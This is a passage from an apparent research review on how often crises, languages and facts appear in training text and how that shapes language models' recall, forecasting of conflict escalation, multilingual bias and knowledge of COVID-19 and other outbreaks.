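Collecting text from more places may not help much with obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, which different teams had assembled in different ways. The rank correlations between corpora were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. An epidemic that rarely appears in one corpus is therefore likely to be rare in the others too.

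### Larger models

In early tests, larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about popular subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the web discusses each subject. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion weights scored 16 percent and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent.

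Kandpal and colleagues found steadier gains on rare facts, but accuracy started low. They extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people who had the text in front of them. That is many orders of magnitude larger than the largest model they tested, so the estimate is best taken as a sign of how slow the gains were.

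*NanoKnow* (2026) partly confirms this pattern. It repeated the measurement on nanochat, an open model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the web text that the educational filter keeps. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models questions at seven levels of obscurity, for example about the founding years of little-known institutions. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 points to the average score. The gain was about 30 points at the fourth level and only 2 at the seventh, where the best commercial models reached 22 to 28 percent. The seventh-level results are partly due to the design, because Li assigned questions to that level when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, had answered them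 wrongly. Some of the correct answers were probably also lucky guesses.

Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models knew hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size. Training methods have improved small models' reasoning, but they don't seem to have increased the number of facts the models know. Developers rarely disclose the size of commercial models, so Li estimated it from the models' scores. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 4.7 trillion weights, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Kandpal's extrapolated model would be about 200,000 times larger than the 4.7 trillion estimate.

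Li scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". The difference matters in an emergency, because an agent that admits ignorance may prompt someone to check.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two of which reversed the direction (asking, for example, who played a first concert at a certain club instead of where a certain band played its first concert). A model had to answer all four correctly in most of its attempts.

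GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning first. For Gemini 3 Pro, the table compares facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
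| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Given these results, the older explanation that large models fail on rare facts because they never learned them needs revising. For facts of this kind, Kandpal's projection now looks too pessimistic. But Calderon and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia, and even the subject of a little-read Wikipedia page is better documented than most of what happened in a local epidemic.

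Research on models' internal representations shows one way frequency could matter. A model represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as a country and its largest city, a single formula converts the vector for any country into the vector from which the model produces the city. The formula is linear, meaning it multiplies the country's vector by a fixed table of numbers and adds a constant.

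Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such formulas in three open models. They tested each formula by using it to alter a vector, for instance so that the model would name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. The success of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the paired names appeared together in the training text. Reliable formulas formed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in one model, 2,000 in another and 4,000 in the smallest. These thresholds applied at every stage of training.

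The models could also answer without such a formula. Given a few examples, one model named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training text. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how many documents a model needs to learn about a particular epidemic.

A model can forget a fact even if it appears often in the training text. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with a billion weights every 20,000 steps of pretraining. Between tests, the model forgot roughly 5 percent of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the intervening text, and learned roughly 8 percent of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

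### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall, as the table shows. Any benefit is surprising for a question such as where a band first played, which has no steps to work through.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two explanations for why reasoning helps a model recall facts. The first is the extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6 percent of one set of difficult questions correctly without reasoning, and 26.2 percent when its reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Real reasoning raised accuracy further because the model tended to list related facts, which made the right answer easier to recall. Giving it a short list of those facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain.

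The second mechanism is risky because the model may invent some of the related facts. When Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact by web search, they found that reasoning with invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. A model trying to recall how health officials contained a little-known outbreak might first invent an infection route and then base its answer on it.

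Li found a smaller benefit from reasoning. Across 30 models tested with and without it, the average gain was 2.3 points, and there was no gain at the hardest level. The two results are compatible if reasoning mainly retrieves what a model has already stored. Reasoning could then help a model recall a fact from a neglected Wikipedia page, but only if the model had learned it.

### Searching for the answer

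Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the question, lets a model answer without having memorized the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, the models were slightly more accurate on rare facts than on common ones, as people were. When an ordinary search program instead picked three paragraphs by matching words, accuracy still improved at every level of frequency, and most on rare facts.

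Retrieved text can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, adding one retrieved paragraph corrected GPT-3 on 17 percent of questions but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10 percent. The paragraph contained the answer for 88 percent of the questions it corrected and 14 percent of those it made wrong. The most accurate method retrieved text only for questions about less popular subjects and relied on the model's memory for the rest. It answered 46.5 percent of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

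Current agents can search several times and compare sources, so they probably do better than a 2022 model given a single paragraph. But frequency still has some effect. The search program that Kandpal and colleagues used was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy rose with how often the answer appeared in the training text, even when the model was given the evidence.

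Scale, reasoning and search have therefore made accuracy depend considerably less on frequency for facts that are clearly recorded somewhere accessible. They have helped much less with the rarest facts. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still describe failures on infrequent, specialized and cultural knowledge as persistent. Search can't find a fact that nobody recorded, and in a fast-moving emergency it may return rumors or outdated information.

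### From facts to decisions

All of these measurements concern short questions with one correct answer. A duty officer with two conflicting forecasts and a river gauge that has stopped reporting must decide whether to evacuate a nursing home now, and that decision can't be reduced to a pair of names for a program to count in a corpus. The height of the river that evening was in no training document, so n is zero, the formula is no help, and she needs someone to go and look at the river.

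The relation between frequency and accuracy does apply to the background facts that support a decision. If an obscure disease can take three weeks to produce symptoms and a model's answer is ten days, an otherwise sensible quarantine plan could release infected people. Such errors are more likely for rare diseases than for influenza, but a search of medical references can fix them.

It is less clear whether frequency also affects judgment, and Kandpal and colleagues left open whether the relation they found holds beyond factual questions. Some older evidence suggests that frequency can affect skills. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave a model with 6 billion weights simple multiplications such as 23 times 18. After two worked examples, its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers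 than for the least common tenth, a gap that someone who knew how to multiply would not show. Even the rarer numbers had appeared millions of times in its training text.

Addition had a gap of about 17 points, and converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, had almost no gap after eight examples. The model seems to have applied the rule when it was easy and relied on familiar cases when it was hard. Current models do arithmetic far better, so the 78-point gap is out of date. But triage and evacuation have no rule as simple as adding a zero, and a model might handle them well only when the situation resembles one that many people have described.

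Li reaches the opposite conclusion about skills in general. Better training can't reduce the space that facts take up in a model, but reasoning and following instructions have become much easier to fit into a small one. On that view, a shortage of documents about an epidemic would harm a model's knowledge of the epidemic much more than its ability to manage one.

How often facts appear in training text may affect a model's judgment indirectly, by influencing which precedents it recalls. If models reason partly by recalling related facts, and popular facts are easier to recall, then a model advising on an unfamiliar outbreak may first recall the 1918 influenza or COVID-19. A small outbreak in one port city might be a better precedent, but the model may not recall it even if it stored the relevant facts. None of these experiments tested this, although it follows fairly naturally from Calderon's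 and Gekhman's combined results.

A test of judgment would have to avoid crises whose outcomes a model has memorized, because the model could give the right advice by remembering what happened. Kandpal's retraining experiment suggests a design in which researchers remove every document about one kind of emergency from a corpus, train a model on the rest, and then give it a series of decisions from such an emergency with the relevant facts supplied. Comparing its decisions with those of a model trained on the full corpus would show how much the missing text mattered. Deleting so many documents and training two models is expensive, and no one appears to have done it for crises.

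## Twenty-two conflict zones and their unequal coverage by region and language

Some crises get little coverage because they were small. Others were very large but happened where few foreign reporters worked, or in a week when another story filled the news. Web corpora have the same gaps, so a model may be trained on little text about some of the deadliest emergencies of recent decades.

### Which disasters reach the news

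*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) found that evening news broadcasts on four American television networks covered about 10 percent of about 5,000 recorded natural disasters between 1968 and 2002.

The researchers then estimated how many deaths would give two otherwise similar disasters the same chance of coverage. For every person killed by a volcano, 40,000 people would have to die in a drought. A disaster in Africa would need about 40 times as many deaths as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?*, which cites the same study, gives the African figure as 45. These numbers come from a statistical model, so they are only rough estimates of the bias.

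Coverage also depended partly on luck. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the networks did not cover the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The United States sent relief only after the earlier storm.

Online news still favors certain kinds of disaster, even though it doesn't have the time limits of a television bulletin. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose after disasters and was strongly related to the number of deaths, but it favored earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

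This bias could particularly reduce coverage of officials' decisions. A drought develops over months, during which officials decide whether to import grain, move herds or ask for foreign help. If reporters arrive only after many people have died, their articles describe the outcome and few of those decisions.

### Articles per conflict event

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured how unevenly English-language news covers armed conflict in 22 countries. For each country, Nemkova calculated

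attention ratio = average monthly articles / average monthly conflict events,

using data from January 2020 to February 2026. The article counts come from GDELT, the automated news database, with each web address counted once. The event counts come from ACLED (the Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset), which records political violence and protests from news, aid organizations and governments.

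Israel had 63.9 articles per event, more than 200 times Myanmar's 0.29. South Sudan had 1.02, Ukraine 4.21 and Iran 12.12. Nemkova classed seven countries with a ratio of 2 or less as under-covered: Myanmar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan, the Central African Republic, Yemen, Somalia and Burkina Faso. She classed four with ratios above 10 as over-covered: Israel, Belarus, Iran and Poland. Belarus and Poland had almost no armed conflict, and Poland's coverage came largely from the arrival of refugees from Ukraine.

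A low number of articles per event can mean few articles or many events. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but it was only in the middle tier because it also had the most events, about 267,000. The under-covered tier therefore tends to include places with constant violence as well as places that reporters neglect. A model's knowledge of a war may depend more on the total number of articles than on the number per event.

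Both counts contain errors. For *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2024), Vesco, Randahl and colleagues asked the staff of a similar event database how far its records understate deaths. On average, the staff believed that an event recorded with one death had killed about two people, and that an event recorded with 100 deaths had killed about 130. An earlier study reviewed in the paper found that international news had reported only 28.5 percent of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. ACLED also depends on reports, so it probably misses more events in places with few reporters. Including the missed events would lower these countries' ratios and widen the gap.

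GDELT leaves out much of the reporting in local languages. Nemkova argues that this also makes the measured gap too small. For a multilingual corpus, the measured gap seems at least as likely to be too large, because adding Burmese articles would raise Myanmar's ratio and adding Arabic ones would raise Yemen's.

### Forecasting escalation from a country's name

Nemkova then tested whether two language models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, could forecast escalation in these countries. Each question named a country and a 30-day period, and the model had to predict whether deaths would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. The models received no other information, so they could rely only on their training. The 660 test cases covered each country for the 30 months from September 2023 to February 2026, and violence escalated in 132 of them.

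For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns several numbers into a probability, using 968 cases from earlier months. Its eleven inputs described the 30 days before the forecast, including the number of deaths and whether violence was increasing. The country's name was not an input.

Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, using precision P (the share of warnings that proved right) and recall R (the share of escalations that the forecaster caught):

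F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Violence escalated in 53 of 210 cases in the under-covered countries, so a forecaster who always predicted escalation there would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.252 and an F1 of 0.403. The table gives the scores by tier, with the number of escalations in each.

| Forecaster | Under-covered (53 of 210) | Middle (74 of 330) | Over-covered (5 of 120) | All (132 of 660) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
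| Always "escalation" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases in the under-covered countries, so its score there matches the constant forecaster's. In the over-covered countries, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in each of the 120 cases and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

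The regression had the best overall score but was not a strong forecaster. In the under-covered countries, 34 of its 117 warnings were right (29 percent), compared with about 25 percent for warnings issued at random. It did much better in the over-covered tier, where it caught all five escalations with 22 warnings. F1 also gives no credit for correctly predicting calm, so a forecaster who never predicted escalation would have scored zero despite being right in 80 percent of all cases.

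### Why event counts made the models worse

In another condition, Nemkova gave the language models ACLED's conflict event counts for each of three earlier months. Both models' overall scores fell sharply. Without the counts, they had often given the same answer for a country every month. With the counts, they attempted to assess whether the trend was an escalation. Nemkova attributes the drop to the models lacking the context to interpret a count in a particular country. Two hundred events in three months mean something different in Myanmar, where violence is constantly high, than in South Sudan, where it is episodic.

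The scoring accounts for part of Llama's decline. In the under-covered countries, its warnings dropped from 210 to 70. A slightly larger share of them were right (30 percent instead of 25), but it caught only 21 of the 53 escalations. GPT-4o became worse on both measures, and 8 of its 43 warnings were correct.

The counts were also poor evidence for this question. They recorded events, but the question was about deaths, and they ended before the 30-day period that the regression used. Nemkova acknowledges that the models might have done better with death counts or a different format.

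The effect also varied by country. In Myanmar, the least-covered of the 22, GPT-4o predicted escalation in all 30 months without the counts. With them, it caught all three escalations and raised only two false alarms. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both models missed all seven escalations once they had the counts. Neither result is reliable with so few escalations per country, but the Myanmar one suggests that a model can sometimes use evidence about a conflict that has had little news coverage.

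### Whether coverage explains the failures

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and that unequal coverage in the training text is the reason. The evidence of sorting is strong, but the evidence that coverage causes it is much weaker.

A forecaster who knows only a country's name and a date can do little except give the same answer every month. Most of the test months probably came after both models' training text ended, so even a perfect memory of the news would not have identified the worst ones. The regression had death counts for the preceding 30 days, and its higher score shows that recent counts are useful. The models never received those counts, so the score gap is not evidence that the models fail to use such data.

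The results for each country imply that Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 months for six better-covered places, including Ukraine, which had the most articles, and Israel, which had the highest ratio. Like Myanmar and Somalia, these places have a reputation for violence, which a model could learn from a few documents or from very many.

The over-covered tier provides little evidence either way because it had only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. Correctly identifying one of them would have raised GPT-4o's recall from 0 to 20 percent.

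News volume is also only a stand-in for training text, which probably also includes encyclopedias, books and United Nations reports. Nemkova acknowledges that the study cannot establish a cause. Both models are several generations old and answer without the long written reasoning that many newer models produce. That reasoning might help a model interpret a series of event counts, but it could not provide information about next month's violence.

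An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a current model the same recent death counts twice, once with the country's real name and once with an invented one. If the forecast changed, the name would be overriding the evidence. Comparing the size of the change across countries would show whether it depended on coverage.

The same research group had earlier found signs that coverage affects how much retrieved news helps. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast monthly deaths in five countries, with and without news summaries and recent death counts. With the added information, its average error fell from 176 to 97 deaths in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The researchers suggest that the Somali news may have been sparse or unreliable. Their tables warrant some caution because the results for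 Ethiopia are identical to four decimal places with and without the added information.

### News by country and language

Most of the officials, doctors and villagers who make decisions during a war in Myanmar or Somalia don't make them in English. Reports in their own languages are more likely to quote them directly, but web archives contain far fewer of these than English reports. Lazzaroni and colleagues used automatic classifiers to identify the language of the articles in their archive, with these results for selected languages.

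| Language | Articles | Share of classified articles |
|---|---|---|
| English | 506.8 million | 37.5% |
| Spanish | 134.8 million | 10.0% |
| Russian | 88.3 million | 6.5% |
| Arabic | 32.1 million | 2.4% |
| Hindi | 20.1 million | 1.5% |
| Greek | 18.5 million | 1.4% |
| Somali | 273,506 | 0.02% |
| Yoruba | 41,548 | 0.003% |

There are about 1,850 English articles for each Somali one. The number of speakers explains little of the difference, since Hindi has dozens of times as many speakers as Greek but only slightly more articles. The counts are less certain for languages with few articles. One classifier found 8,035 articles in Javanese and another found 49,112.

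The archive is also uneven by publishers' country. Publishers in the United States produced 22.2 percent of the articles, followed by those in Germany (5.5 percent), Italy (4.5 percent) and France (4.1 percent). Ukraine's share was 1.5 percent, and none of Nemkova's seven under-covered countries was among the top fifteen. The researchers could not identify a country for 16.6 percent of the articles. These figures don't measure which countries the articles cover, since an American newspaper may report on Yemen.

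### State media in small languages

When a language has little text on the web, one kind of publisher can supply a large share of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. These outlets accounted for 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the pages in each English crawl, but 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen, 7.8 percent in Belarusian, 6.5 percent in Amharic and 5.9 percent in Pashto.

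State media include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a high share of state media pages does not always mean propaganda. In Hausa, state media supplied 7.0 percent of the pages, but governments controlled the editorial content of only 2.7 percent of those, compared with 58.5 percent in Uyghur and 83.3 percent in Arabic. During an emergency in a region where the government controls most of the news, these pages would probably record officials' announcements far better than their uncertainties.

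English is changing in the same direction, though from a much lower level. Among the state media pages in English crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the late increase happened because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, and the agency that runs Voice of America moved from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 classifications, the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent.

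In coverage of the war in Ukraine, the balance between the two sides can depend on language. To compare government-controlled outlets, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. In the two countries' own languages, they collected 31,000 and 17,951. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had rejoined Russia, and the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had annexed it. State media make up so little of the English web that private newspapers probably outweigh both. An AI agent that searches the web during a crisis could still retrieve mainly one side's account, particularly if the other side's outlets are behind paywalls or publish little in the language of the search.

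Experiments in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provide evidence that such text can change a model's answers. In the Chinese part of an open corpus, 1.64 percent of documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed official sites would miss most of them.

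The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights, on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favorably than the original did almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The experiment used a small, old model that had been pretrained on little Chinese text, so the effect on a large multilingual model could be much smaller.

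### Answers that change with the language of the question

A language model can give different answers about the same war when asked in different languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) studied this effect by comparing ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths when asked in Arabic versus Hebrew, and in Turkish versus Kurdish. Such a difference would matter to a relief agency that uses death estimates to decide where to send staff.

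Newer models still show differences of this kind, at least in their opinions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for 67,200 answers in total. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a scale from −100 to 100.

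The models favored Ukraine in every language, but by different margins. The balance, where negative values favor Ukraine, was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. In countries whose languages produced less pro-Ukrainian answers, survey respondents tended to view Russia more favorably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and governments tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies.

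Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging in different languages entered the training text, but did not examine that text. Weak language skills could explain some of the pattern, because a model that understood a Sango statement poorly might give a middling rating, which would move the balance towards zero and look like sympathy for Russia. This explanation is less plausible for Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of text, so what people write in those languages probably matters too.

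Models may also learn stereotypes about groups of people created by war. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) tested six open models on 1,007 sets of sentences about veterans and people displaced within their own country. Each set contains a stereotype, such as the claim that displaced people constantly depend on assistance, and a sentence that counters it. The study measured how much the probability of each sentence rose or fell when it was about the group instead of "people". A score of 50 percent means a model favored the stereotype as often as the alternative.

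For displaced people, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights favored the stereotype 73.9 percent of the time in Ukrainian, and Qwen3 with 8 billion did so 68.1 percent of the time. Both were close to balanced in English. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights did the reverse, favoring the stereotype 36.1 percent of the time in Ukrainian and 68.6 percent in English. Some of these differences may come from the wording, because the English sentences are machine translations that no person had yet reviewed. The models are also small, and an assistant used to distribute aid would probably run on a larger one.

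A study of Ukrainian local news from 2014 to 2018 found that it often portrayed people displaced from the Donbas region as passive and dependent on aid. If models learned this stereotype from such articles, training on more of them would add Ukrainian text about the war but also strengthen the stereotype.

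## The surge of text about COVID-19

Newspapers neglected some of the deadliest recent wars, but they wrote more about COVID-19 than about almost anything else in their history. Hardly any text about the disease existed before January 2020, but by April about half of English-language news was about it. The change was abrupt enough to serve as a natural experiment. Comparing models trained on text from before 2020 with later models, which learned from an enormous amount of text about the pandemic, could show how a model performs in a crisis missing from its training text, and whether so much text about one epidemic prepares it for a different one.

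### From a few dozen mentions to half the news

In *The Coronavirus Corpus*, Davies (2021) describes extracting articles about the pandemic from an archive of online newspapers and magazines in 20 English-speaking countries. The word "coronavirus" appeared in the archive fewer than 30 times between July and December 2019, and nearly 20,000 times a day at its peak in March 2020. Davies included articles that named the virus or the disease at least three times, or that had a word such as "lockdown", "quarantine" or "ventilator" in the title. He checked samples of the articles selected by title from April, May and June 2020, and found that 96 to 99 percent dealt with the pandemic at least to some degree.

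| Month | Articles about COVID-19 | Share of all words in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 12,574 | 3.4% |
| February 2020 | 24,178 | 8.0% |
| March 2020 | 144,482 | 41.9% |
| April 2020 | 160,599 | 50.9% |
| July 2020 | 103,306 | 33.4% |
| December 2020 | 65,883 | 26.8% |
| February 2021 | 56,103 | 24.5% |

The web page of *The Coronavirus Corpus* gives a final size of 1.49 billion words in 1.87 million texts, covering January 2020 to December 2022. Its monthly counts add up to about 2.05 million texts, so the total is approximate. About half of the texts date from 2020. By December 2022 the monthly number had fallen to 17,586, and collection stopped then because newspapers were publishing relatively few articles about the pandemic.

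This collection is less than 0.01% of the size of Essential-Web, a 24-trillion-token corpus. But it samples only English-language news, not scientific papers, government guidance, forums or text in other languages, so a large pretraining corpus probably contains far more text about the pandemic.

### The world wars and the 1918 influenza

The Economist's *The Biggest Story Ever?* (2020) compared the pandemic with older events by searching every article the magazine had published since 1843 and the New York Times archives back to 1851. The Economist's first article on the virus appeared on 16 January 2020, when the authorities had confirmed 42 infections and one death. In late March, 80 percent of its articles mentioned the virus or the disease. Over all of 2020, the share was just under half in both publications.

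Only the world wars came close to COVID-19 in their share of news coverage. The word "war" appeared in 53 percent of the Economist's articles in 1915 and 54 percent in 1941, and in 39 percent of the New York Times's in 1918 and 37 percent in 1942. These counts include passing mentions, so they overstate how many articles were mainly about the war or the pandemic.

The 1918 influenza pandemic received much less coverage. Neither publication used "flu" or "influenza" in more than about 10 percent of its articles in any year, although the Economist notes that the 1918 influenza killed far more people than COVID-19 had by December 2020. COVID-19's share of articles was nearly five times as large. The First World War probably explains part of the difference, since it was filling the same newspapers in 1918. A model trained on these archives would learn much more about COVID-19 than about the deadlier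 1918 pandemic.

### What reporters wrote as the pandemic unfolded

Most of this text was written before anyone knew how the pandemic would end. In *Covid-19 in the news*, Jiang and Hyland studied 1,000 articles from each month of 2020 from Davies's corpus. In January, reporters most often described symptoms as "flu-like". By May and June, they were writing about "tell-tale" symptoms, and in November they were explaining how to distinguish the disease from a cold. Officials and experts featured heavily in the early months, and workers, students and children became more prominent later.

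Davies found similar changes. In March 2020, writers expected schools and businesses to reopen in April, but by late April they expected a much longer disruption. Articles about masks were at first about making and donating them, then from about June about wearing and requiring them.

These articles are a partial answer to the hindsight claim, because they record mistaken expectations that a later history might leave out. They show that people planned for a closure of a few weeks, and when they stopped doing so. But reporters could write that a government had closed its schools without knowing which forecasts ministers had read or which alternatives they had rejected. Quality filters that favor educational text also remove about nine-tenths of news, so some models may learn about the pandemic mainly from later summaries.

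### Language models from before the pandemic

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how a language model performs on text written after its training period. They trained one model on documents published up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that extended through 2018 and 2019, then tested both on the same unseen documents from 2018 and 2019.

Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts each next word:

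perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i),

where N is the number of words and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A perplexity of 22 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely words. On three collections of news and scientific abstracts, the outdated model's perplexity was 6, 8 and 16 percent higher than the up-to-date model's, and the gap widened as the test documents became more recent.

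Common nouns accounted for much of the overall decline, but predictions of names and numbers worsened fastest. Predictions worsened more on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The outdated model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words.

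The model partly recovered once it had seen one of these words earlier in the same document. Its perplexity was 695 the first time a word appeared and 76 the second time, but the second figure rose above 2,700 if the first mention was no longer within the text the model could process. When models were given 2009 news articles and asked questions about them, one trained on news up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained through 2009, so the outdated model lacked facts rather than the ability to read about them.

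Making the model 60 percent larger improved its predictions overall but did not slow their decline. By the end of 2019, a smaller, up-to-date model made better predictions. Continually updating the model's weights on new documents reduced perplexity on new words from 110 to 66, but it also made the model forget older text. The test documents ended in 2019, so they included no text about the pandemic, although Lazaridou and colleagues cite "COVID-19" as the most notable recent example of a new word. Their models had fewer than half a billion weights, and current agents can search for recent news, so the sizes of these effects are of historical interest.

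In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained models on web text collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on news from 2011. The later the training text was collected, the worse the models predicted the news. A model can therefore lose accuracy on old crises too, if later text crowds out text from the time of the crisis.

### Adapting models in the first months

Researchers began adapting existing language models almost immediately. They mostly used BERT, which learns by filling in missing words and which people then train to classify text. *COVID-Twitter-BERT* (Müller, Salathé and Kummervold, 2020), released in May, continued BERT's pretraining on a large collection of tweets about the pandemic. It reported a "marginal improvement" of 10 to 30 percent over the original on five classification tasks, with the largest gains on text about COVID-19.

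It is not clear how much of this kind of gain came from learning about the disease. *Mining Coronavirus (COVID-19) Posts in Social Media* (2020) tested this on the task of finding tweets that reported positive cases. Unmodified BERT had an F1 score of 0.645. Further pretraining on 35 million ordinary tweets from 2018 and 2019 raised it to 0.666, while pretraining on tweets about the coronavirus instead raised it to 0.676. Tweets written before the virus appeared therefore produced about two-thirds as much improvement, presumably because they taught the model how people write on Twitter.

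*Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2021) evaluated fifteen models on five datasets of social media posts, news articles and scientific papers. Models tailored to COVID-19 with specialized text had no significant advantage over general-purpose ones. Recognizing misinformation may depend on features that false claims share across subjects, or the general models may already have been good enough.

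### Tests on other outbreaks

A direct test of transfer from COVID-19 to other outbreaks would compare how well two models handle another outbreak when they differ only in whether their training text covers the pandemic. No one appears to have published such a test. Research on mpox, H5N1 bird flu and invented viruses provides only indirect evidence.

In *PoxVerifi*, Kolluri (2022) trained a classifier to judge claims about mpox. It was 96 percent accurate in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. The dataset contained only 225 claims, according to *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026). Since 170 of them were true, a classifier that called every claim true would have been 76 percent accurate. Kolluri's classifier also learned directly from mpox claims, so its accuracy is not evidence that text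 about COVID-19 helped.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tests how consistently two recent models answer questions that members of the public have asked about H5N1 bird flu. Consistency matters to someone seeking advice, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *EpiQAL* (2026) tests knowledge more broadly, using questions built from research on neglected tropical diseases. The models that did best on its original questions also did best on questions from articles published in March 2026, after all but one of these models had been released. Memorized articles therefore don't explain the ranking, but the benchmark doesn't show how much of the models' knowledge came from text about COVID-19.

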